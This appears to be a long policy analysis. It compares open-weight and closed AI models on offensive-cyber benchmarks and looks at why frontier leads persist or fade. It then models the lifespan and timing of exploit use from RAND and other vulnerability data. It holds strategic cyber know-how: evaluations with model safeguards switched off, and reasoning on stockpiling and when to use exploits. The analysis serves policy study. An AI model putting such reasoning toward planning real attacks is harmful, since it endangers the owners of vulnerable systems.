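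The estimate uses a cyber version of the ECI. Epoch AI built the first version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. The benchmarks include AISI's narrow tasks and simulated networks, so the AISI and Epoch AI estimates aren't fully independent. Many of the other scores are reported by the developers themselves, and the number of attempts a model gets varies between tests.

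One advantage of the index over older cyber tests is that it includes some that the best models aren't close to solving. Epoch AI found that two leading models performed about equally well on the older tests but very differently on harder ones released later. Tests that are too easy can also make a lag look shorter than it is.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) repeats an earlier claim that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level of capability, which would make the lag about four months, from April to August. Epoch AI's figures put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lambert's argument is mainly about harm. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, there was little public sign of serious damage. But that is weak evidence of how capable the model is, since defenders may have been working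 harder or attackers may have been slow to adopt it. Lambert became less confident after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October.

### Why the cyber estimates differ

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises research that, like METR's, rates models by how long their tasks take people. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 succeeded on half of the tasks that take experts a little over three hours. GLM-5, an earlier model from Z.ai, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. The main cyber estimates for 2026 are:

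| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Tasks timed by human experts | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Just under 7 months |

Whether the tests were secret doesn't explain much of this spread. AISI used its own tasks and CAISI's main cyber tests were public, but both estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind.

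Task length probably explains more, since GLM-5.2's lag was longest on the 32-step network. Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Suppose the 32 steps are independent and equally hard. A model that completes the attack in seven of ten attempts must succeed at each step 98.9% of the time, and a model that completes it once in ten attempts must succeed 93.1% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two models would score about six percentage points apart. Real attacks are less regular, since models tend to stall at particular steps. AISI says its results can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a cyber skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

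Tests by Irregular, an AI security firm, show the same pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model the firm had seen complete one of its multi-stage attack scenarios, which closed models began completing in early 2026. On the hardest set, which involves open-ended research on real software, it made progress but had no confirmed successes. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying reliable over a long operation.

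GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios (23%) at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI lists results for leading closed models on Irregular's scenarios as the share of all runs that succeeded, which is a stricter measure. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, in 37%. If the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3's share of successful runs could not be higher than 23% and was probably lower.

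A larger token budget can raise a model's score substantially. When researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex up to 10 million tokens for each task it had failed, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That length has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the gain equaled about ten months of progress. Part of it may come from getting a second try, because the researchers reran only the failed tasks. A larger budget also need not change the lag if it helps open-weight and closed models equally. When AISI repeated its narrow tests with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

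Open-weight models also catch up faster in some skills than in others. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber but six months behind overall. Cyber was one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest areas, and mathematics was one of its strongest. In Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Lags in particular skills can therefore be longer than a general lag of four months, so a government worried about one dangerous skill needs to measure that skill directly.

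Closed frontier models have improved since these tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions available to the public. AISI has not yet published results for other developers' models on this network, so there is no open-weight result to compare, and the lag at this level of skill can't be measured until a rival catches up.

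## Why rivals catch up and what could make a lead last

A developer that sets out to match a leading model pays less than the leader did, because by then some of the leader's methods have leaked, the same result takes less computing power, and nobody doubts that it is possible. These savings explain why lags are so short, but not why the same few companies keep reaching new capabilities first.

### Why following is cheaper than leading

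Methods spread through papers, gossip and staff who change employers, but papers now reveal less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think that new methods now spread mainly when employees switch companies.

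This may not help followers more than leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), researchers also move towards the companies with the most computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Leaders can also read whatever open-weight developers publish.

A follower can still get a long way with little information. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard test, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half the computing power. The team can't have copied the details from DeepMind's full paper, which came out on the same day as the team's own.

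Just knowing that something works saves a follower from spending money on dead ends. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

But these savings are limited. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy what other developers had learned. Even a developer that learned the whole training recipe on the day a model was released might need three months to train its own. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after the closed model it matched, so Moonshot was probably already working along similar lines.

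The computing power needed for a fixed level of capability also falls about sixfold each year, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. Pilz and colleagues give an older example, an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

How long a lag should this produce? Suppose the leader has R times as much computing power as the follower, the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of E each year, and both sides' computing power grows by a factor of G each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after T years, where

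$$T = \frac{\log R}{\log (E \times G)}$$

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so 10 is a reasonable value for R. With E at 6 and no growth in computing power, T is about 15 months. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If followers' computing power grows at the same rates, T falls to between nine and ten months.

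That is close to the lag on private benchmarks and longer than the lag on public ones. Copied methods could explain the difference, and so could the choice of R, since total budgets may differ more than the computing power used for each side's best model.

Followers can also train on answers from the leader's model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but doesn't close it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) adds that wider use of distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales to China.

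### From the frontier to a gaming computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within about a year. The best open-weight models that could run on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch AI estimated the largest compressed model that would fit in each card's memory, which was about 28 billion parameters for the previous card and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the best models of any size, and measured the time gap between them. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which includes the other two. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote on which of two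 answers they prefer.

The longest figure may be the most realistic, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The calculation also allows only about 8,000 tokens of working text, while some reasoning models were already averaging 20,000 per answer. Longer texts take up memory that the model needs. The result is therefore better evidence about answering questions than about long tasks such as attacking a company network.

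### How a leader stays ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues argue that the same improvements that let followers catch up also let the leader go further. In their model, a developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, p:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here f_h is hardware efficiency and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

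If efficiency improves tenfold every two years, a capability that a developer with a $1 billion training budget reaches today will be affordable to one with $100 million in two years and to one with $10 million in four. By then, the richest developer's budget will buy what would have cost $100 billion at the start, so the order of the three won't have changed even though all of them have the old capability.

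This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. The largest developers have raised their spending fastest, keep some discoveries secret and sometimes design their own chips, all of which should widen the lead. Open-weight releases narrow it, because they let people use a capability without paying to train a model.

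Existing AI capabilities get cheaper, but new ones remain expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on using more expensive models.

The record of who leads also fits the argument. In Epoch AI's comparison, Chinese developers repeatedly matched earlier American levels from 2023 to the end of 2025 but never took first place. The argument fits the small group of rich developers better than any one of them, though, because OpenAI and Google have taken first place from each other several times since March 2025. Money also doesn't guarantee efficiency. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably weak for the computing power that went into them.

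The prediction that rising investment widens the lead has weaker support. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to figures from Epoch AI and Mozilla, the lead of closed models over open-weight ones on the ECI stayed between 5 and 8 points over roughly the same period. The most likely explanation is that followers' budgets grew nearly as fast. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much.

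A leader can also lose its advantage by reaching a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth almost nothing and rivals can catch up. The ECI shows no general ceiling, but many everyday uses may have one. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The lead lasts longer on the hardest work, such as building browser exploits, where Kimi K3 failed all 41 of the British and American tests.

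### Models that nobody outside can test

Public estimates of a lag compare release dates, but a developer can use a model before releasing it. If the leader holds its models for three months before release and a rival holds its own for one month, the true lag is two months longer than the measured one. The error equals the difference between the two delays, which outsiders usually don't know.

Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic was using heavily in August for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic reported a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though smaller than the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company says it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

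The hidden part of the lead may have been larger by November. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. This is good evidence that the public indices understate the American lead, but without scores for these models, we can't calculate by how many points or months.

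Keeping a model private might also lengthen a lead, since rivals can't train on its answers. The case of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release, suggests that the effect is limited. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites an American developer's finding that, five months later, an open-weight model from Z.ai could build complete exploits at a comparable level. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores somewhat below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's broader cyber index, so five months may understate the lead, but a rival still came close within half a year.

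### Chip controls and the nine-month figure

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, and Chinese developers have partly got around this by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large clusters abroad, those equivalent to roughly 750 or more Nvidia H100 chips.

Ahmed's report that the American lead might be as long as nine months appears to come from an internal estimate at DeepSeek. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek researchers thought in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they could no longer distill American models at all. So nine months is a forecast for one company under a condition that hasn't been met. It also predates the new chip rule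 and isn't mainly about chips.

Other signs of delay are more direct. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that American safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model, and that the chip rule could push its release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies.

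Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as competitive at release as before. The lag grows until the next release, so its average is the lag at release plus half the interval between releases. If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its average lag would grow by three months. The average lag of the best Chinese model would grow by less if other developers released models in between.

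The formula for T gives another rough estimate. If the new rule halved followers' computing power once and growth then continued as before, the lag would grow by two and a half to five months, depending on how fast computing power was growing. If followers' computing power stopped growing while the leader's kept quadrupling, the lag would grow by about five months every year. A control that limits growth therefore matters far more in the long run than one that cuts computing power once.

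Chinese developers can respond by using chips more efficiently. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.4 in late November and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size. Chinese developers may also smuggle chips, and China may eventually make enough of its own. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about the years after that.

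Controls affect only the part of Chinese capability that depends on the United States. The December post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates this part, which includes smuggled chips and distilled answers, from what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data. The measured lag combines the two, so it can't by itself show how fast China would advance if American developers slowed down.

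### AI that speeds up AI research

Chip controls hold followers back. A leader could also extend its lead by using its best models to build better ones, since it would have stronger models than its rivals and more computing power to run copies of them. Epoch AI lists this as another source of uncertainty in its forecast, because it could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

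Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. But writing code is only part of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

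In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

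The two reports are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic estimated how much of the work AI leads, while Google DeepMind looked at how fast its models improve. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude finished its part instantly, the whole process would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude were only twice as fast as people, the speed-up would be 15%. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if researchers spend their time waiting for experiments, which use most of the computing power at AI companies.

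Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, had said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

### What a self-reinforcing lead would look like

A self-reinforcing lead would change some measurements much sooner than others. The usual measure of lag is the time since the leader passed the rival's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the writer scaling01 contrasts this with a forward-looking lag, which is the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. The two lags are equal when both sides advance at the same steady pace.

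Suppose that both sides gain 14 points a year and the rival is 7 points behind. Then the leader doubles its pace and the rival doesn't:

| | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in points | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Lag, looking back | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

If a leader six months ahead doubles its pace while its rival's pace stays the same, its lead in points doubles after six months. The lag in time is still six months, because the rival is only then finishing the levels that the leader reached before it sped up. A steady six-month lag is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. The leader's own pace is a better early sign, and in simulations Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of pace within two to three months. If the lead were self-reinforcing,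 the leader's pace would keep rising, and its lead in points would grow faster and faster.

No public data series shows a self-reinforcing lead. Frontier progress sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, but Epoch AI has found a linear trend since September of that year, with no further acceleration. Closed models' lead in points has shown no sustained growth. In Mozilla's data on task length, open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones, the opposite of what a self-reinforcing lead would produce.

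The comparison of 17 benchmarks comes closest to showing that automated research helps a lead last, since the lag it measures has grown since January 2025 on both public and private tests. But that growth began more than a year before Claude was leading even 1% of Anthropic's research, so automated research can't explain most of it. Measuring from January 2025 also makes the growth look larger, because DeepSeek-R1 had brought the lag to its lowest point then.

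The data could still be too old to show a recent change. Anthropic's 26% is from August 2026, and much of the evidence on the lead in points is from earlier in the year. Raschka's figures run to December and show open-weight models only two to three months behind in the second half of 2026, but those are backward-looking lags, which are slow to reflect a change. A speed-up would also appear first in models like Model 2, which Anthropic uses for research and doesn't plan to release.

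## How long exploits stay usable

A secret exploit works until someone fixes the flaw it relies on, and its holder seldom knows in advance when that will happen. Smeets calls cyberweapons transitory for this reason and describes their life as a series of events in which a programmer introduces a flaw, someone discovers it, an attacker exploits it, the vendor learns of it, the public learns of it, and the vendor releases a patch. The order can vary, since vendors also fix flaws that no attacker has used.

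Hall and Rowe doubt that cyberweapons are single-use, but add that these weapons can still be perishable, losing effectiveness over time even when nobody uses them. How long an exploit lasts in storage therefore needs to be measured separately from how long it lasts after an attack.

Smeets offers six propositions about why some cyberweapons last longer than others, based on the technical features and the attacker and defender characteristics described earlier. The payload matters because, as Hall and Rowe point out, victims quickly notice a weapon that shuts down a whole system, while a spying tool can go unnoticed for much longer. Having more targets has mixed effects, because it makes it more likely that one of them will detect the attack, but also that some will be slow to install the patch.

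According to Smeets, the short life of cyberweapons not only favours great powers but also changes the incentives for states to work together on offensive operations. The incentives probably change because sharing an exploit with an ally increases the risk of exposure, which matters little if the exploit will soon expire anyway. Smeets adds that the short life means military cyber programmes need a different funding structure from conventional weapons programmes. A tank bought this year will still work in ten years, whereas a state that stops paying for new exploits will see its stock shrink.

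### An average life of 6.9 years

The best data on how long exploits last in practice comes from a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, which covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private research group that the study calls BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart think the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold.

Ablon and Bogart measured an exploit's life from when BUSBY discovered the flaw to when an outsider discovered it and made it public. They could do this for 127 of the exploits. About half of these were still secret when the data ended in March 2016, so their full lives were unknown. To account for this, Ablon and Bogart used the methods medical researchers use when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They estimated that a quarter of exploits become public within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three quarters within 9.53 years.

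The average of 6.9 years depends on a further assumption, because nobody has seen how long the longest-lived exploits last. Ablon and Bogart assumed that an exploit faces the same risk of discovery at every age. The average life is then the total time under observation divided by the number of exploits that became public. With 63 such exploits, an average of 6.9 years implies about 435 years of combined observation. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 5.4 to 8.8 years.

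This figure probably overstates how long an exploit works against a target that installs every update. The calculation leaves out 21 exploits that stopped working on current versions because the vendor rewrote the code, even though no one had publicly identified the flaw. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that such rewriting disables more of their exploits than rediscovery does. The calculation also leaves out 13 exploits for products that vendors no longer maintain. These exploits may work for as long as anyone runs the software.

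The nine exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders stayed usable for less time. None was still secret and working on current software when the data ended, and the seven that became public lasted 1.4 years on average. Nine is a small sample, but the result suggests that a state that buys exploits may lose them faster than one that finds software flaws itself.

Ablon and Bogart also looked for features that predict a long life, comparing types of flaw, operating systems, open and closed source code, and ways of attacking. They found none that were statistically significant. Exploits that work over a network lasted 5.1 years on average and those that need prior access to the machine lasted 7.6, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. These results don't support Smeets's view that the type of flaw matters, though the sample may have been too small to show an effect. The study also can't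 test the role of the payload, which matters mainly once an attack has begun.

### What happens to 100 exploits

If the risk of discovery is constant, the share of exploits that are still secret after t years is

$$S(t) = e^{-t/6.9}$$

The yearly loss rate is 1/6.9, or 14.5%. A stock of 100 loses slightly fewer than 14.5 exploits in the first year, because the rate applies to a number that falls as the year goes on. The results are:

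| Time in storage | Still secret, out of 100 | Range from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 95 | 94 to 96 |
| 1 year | 87 | 83 to 89 |
| 5 years | 48 | 40 to 57 |

The curve fits RAND's quartiles well for older exploits but less well for new ones. On the curve, half the exploits are gone after 4.8 years and three quarters after 9.6, close to the measured 5.07 and 9.53. But the curve has a quarter gone after two years, compared with a measured year and a half. At that faster early rate, about 94 of the 100 would survive four months and 83 would survive a year.

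A constant risk also means that old exploits are no closer to discovery than new ones. An exploit that has stayed secret for five years will, on average, stay secret for another 6.9 years. Some of the developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed would expect old exploits to outlast new ones, because they thought the best sign that an exploit would last was that other researchers had already searched that kind of code thoroughly.

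A state can guard against losing an exploit by holding several for the same target. If it has three, each with an independent 13.5% chance of becoming public within a year, the chance of losing all three in that year is about one in 400. The real risk is higher, because researchers who hear of one flaw tend to search the same code for others. A new defence can also disable a whole class of exploits. The exploits that BUSBY found in 2010 did worse than those from any other year, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that defences introduced from 2011 may be the reason.

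### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart also found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock in the median year. To get this figure, they counted the exploits that had become public by the end of each year, removed them and carried the rest forward. The same method gives 0.87% for periods of 90 days and 40% for the whole 14 years, so the rate means little without its time interval.

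The median yearly loss of 5.7% seems inconsistent with an average life of 6.9 years, since a stock that lost 5.7% every year would have an average life of about 17 years. The two figures probably differ because losses were uneven. The standard deviation of the yearly results was 6.8 percentage points, more than the median, so a few bad years probably caused much of the loss, and a median hardly reflects how bad they were. The yearly calculation also covers exploits that the survival analysis left out. A state planning its stock would be safer assuming an average loss of 13 or 14% a year.

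Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a rediscovery rate of 12.7%. They examined 2,679 flaws that people had reported to software makers, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many had been reported by at least two independent parties:

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
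| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These are corrected figures from October 2017. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledges that many of the duplicate Chrome reports in the July version came from Google's own automated testing system or from one person reporting twice. It also withdraws a claim about how many of the National Security Agency's secret flaws others would rediscover, because there is no systematic public information about what the agency holds.

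Herr and colleagues reject RAND's low rate, but the two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how many flaws kept secret by a private team became public. Herr and colleagues measured how many flaws reported by one person were also reported by another. Their sample excludes flaws that nobody found or that every finder kept secret, so it probably favours flaws that are easy to find, which would raise the rate.

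Other features of their data lower the measured rediscovery rate. People have little reason to report a flaw after the patch is out, so Herr and colleagues could observe most duplicates only in the weeks or months before a fix. Of the Chrome flaws, 6.9% had a second report within a month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. The increase may have slowed because patches ended the reporting, rather than because flaws that survive their first months are safe from rediscovery. Incomplete records also hide some duplicates. Two groups found Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

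RAND's survival curve implies that 13.5% of secret exploits become public in their first year, close to the 12.7% in Herr and colleagues' study. The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline rates suggest, although the match is partly coincidence, given how different the samples are.

There is very little direct evidence about a state's own stock of exploits. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and others had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak. Herr and colleagues mention the resulting 20% rediscovery rate but warn against relying on it, because nobody outside the agency knows how large its stock was or whether the leaked part was typical.

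### After the first attack

Exploits appear to last a much shorter time once they are used. Hall and Rowe cite a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras, which found that attacks using zero-day exploits went on for an average of 312 days before discovery, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. RAND's average of 6.9 years is about eight times as long.

That ratio is only a rough guide. The 312-day average covers only attacks that someone eventually detected, and including undetected ones would raise it. RAND's figure isn't limited to unused exploits. One team of developers told Ablon and Bogart that 99% of its exploits went to customers, and another said the share was closer to half. None of the developers interviewed believed that a customer's operation had exposed one of their exploits, but developers don't learn whether customers use what they buy.

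An exploit can also stay useful against careless targets after it is discovered. When OpenSSL released the patch for Heartbleed in April 2014, about 600,000 websites were at risk. Two months later only half had installed it, and in January 2017 a search still found almost 200,000 vulnerable devices. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the EternalBlue exploit in March 2017, yet criminals used EternalBlue two months later to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

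By then the attacker is no longer the only one who can use the flaw. In one case that Hall and Rowe describe, Microsoft released a patch on 11 November 2014, someone published an exploit for the flaw the next day, and by the 14th there was evidence of attacks. A government agency that patches within days may be safe from an exploit that still works on thousands of other machines.

### When to use an exploit

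The holder of an exploit has to weigh the value of using it today against the chance of a more important attack later. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple model of this choice with two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that an exploit left unused now will still work next year. Stealth, S, is the chance that an exploit used now will still work next year.

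The holder knows how much is at stake this year, but for future years knows only how likely each level of stakes is. The best policy is to pick a threshold and attack whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they do so in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of a gain worth 1 next year. The exploit's value, V, is then

$$V = q(G + wSV) + (1-q)wPV$$

The first term covers years when the holder attacks, collects the gain and may keep the exploit. The second covers years when the holder waits. Solving for V gives

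$$V = \frac{qG}{1 - wP + qw(P - S)}$$

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. Persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and w is 0.9. A holder who attacks whenever the stakes are at least 3 does so in two thirds of years and gains 4.5 on average each time. The exploit is then worth 3/0.52, or 5.77, which is the most any threshold gives. Attacking every year lowers the value slightly, to 5.47, while waiting for a 6 cuts it by about half, to 2.94.

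Persistence and stealth both make an exploit more valuable, but they have opposite effects on timing. High persistence favours waiting, because the exploit will probably still work when the stakes are higher. High stealth favours early use, because an attack is unlikely to reveal the exploit. If stealth in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.8, using the exploit adds no risk of losing it, and the best policy is to attack every year. This fits Smeets's suggestion that the short life of cyberweapons may explain why states deploy them less than spying tools, since a weapon that causes visible damage may work only once, while a quiet spying tool can be used every year.

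Axelrod and Iliev assumed that persistence could be close to 1, based on an early finding that only 3 to 5% of browser flaws were found twice. The later studies suggest it is lower, with RAND's survival curve giving 0.87. For stealth, if attacks end at a constant rate and last 312 days on average, the chance that one lasts a full year is 0.31. With these values and the same die, the best threshold is still 3.

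The best threshold rises if the most important occasions matter far more than ordinary ones, as Axelrod and Iliev think they do in international affairs. Suppose the six levels of stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If persistence and stealth stay the same, the holder should wait for stakes of 16 or 32. The holder would then attack in only a third of years, so a quiet period is weak evidence that a rival has no exploits.

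One of Axelrod and Iliev's cases is the Stuxnet worm, which disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. They argue that it had low persistence because it relied on four zero-day exploits. If each exploit had RAND's 87% chance of surviving a year and the risks were independent, all four would survive the year only 56% of the time. Its designers also made it stealthy, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high too. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, all three conditions favour using a weapon quickly, as Stuxnet's makers apparently did.

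In another case, a state appears to have acted too early, judged by the model. In 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China supplied 97% of world exports at the time, and would probably have kept its hold on the market for years if it had not stopped exporting. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to save this leverage for a more serious dispute.

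Soon after the paper appeared, a University of Kent blog post objected that the model requires users to guess probabilities and quantify effects that nobody can measure. This is a fair objection to using the model to choose an attack date. The directions of the effects are more reliable than the exact thresholds because they don't depend on precise inputs.

The model also treats the exploit as irreplaceable, which is a bigger limitation for comparing states. A state that can easily replace its exploits can justify attacking when less is at stake. Replacing one can be quick once researchers have found a suitable flaw. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, although the slowest case took more than two and a half years.

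### Figures from before AI bug-finding

All these measurements predate AI systems that can find software flaws. RAND's data end in 2016, Herr and colleagues' data end in 2017, and the 312-day figure is older than both. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more bug-hunting of any kind would reduce persistence, lower prices, and lead holders to use their exploits sooner and for less important purposes.

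Their model and RAND's survival curve can show how large these effects might be. The faster rates in this table are hypothetical, and the thresholds assume the die example with stealth at half of persistence:

| Rate of discovery | Average life | Still secret after 4 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in RAND's data | 6.9 years | 95 of 100 | 87 | 48 | 3 |
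| Twice as fast | 3.5 years | 91 | 75 | 23 | 2 |
| Ten times as fast | 8 months | 62 | 23 | 0 | 1 |

If discovery were twice as fast, most exploits would still last more than a year. If it were ten times as fast, a state could no longer rely on a stockpile of exploits for long and would do best to use each one at the first opportunity.

AI could also change which flaws people find. Ablon and Bogart thought private and public discoveries might overlap little because the two groups use different techniques. They noted that even deeply buried flaws could be rediscovered often if everyone searched in the same way. If vendors, criminals and rival states all use similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws, and secret exploits would then become public faster than we would expect from the total number of discoveries.

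The rise in reported vulnerabilities in 2026 suggests that discovery has sped up, but it doesn't show how fast states are now losing usable exploits. Many of the reported flaws may be ones that no state held, and some may be in recently written code. Some exploits could also keep working after their flaws are known if vendors have a backlog of reports to fix.

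## Whether a fading AI lead resembles a depleted exploit stock

A stock of exploits mostly fades through depletion, while an AI lead mostly fades because rivals catch up.

### Cause by cause

| Cause | What the holder of an exploit loses | What an AI leader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The capability, suddenly, if the victim detects the attack and repairs the flaw | Some exclusivity, gradually, as rivals train on the model's answers |
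| Disclosure | Exclusivity at once, then the capability as users install the fix | Exclusivity, at once if the weights get out and gradually if methods do |
| Repair by the defender | The capability, suddenly on each machine and gradually across all of them | Nothing in general, though a hacking model has fewer flaws to work with |
| Independent discovery | Exclusivity, suddenly and often without knowing it, and the capability too if the finder reports the flaw | Exclusivity, usually within months |
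| Rivals' progress | Little, unless rivals find the same flaws | Exclusivity, gradually, and then first place |

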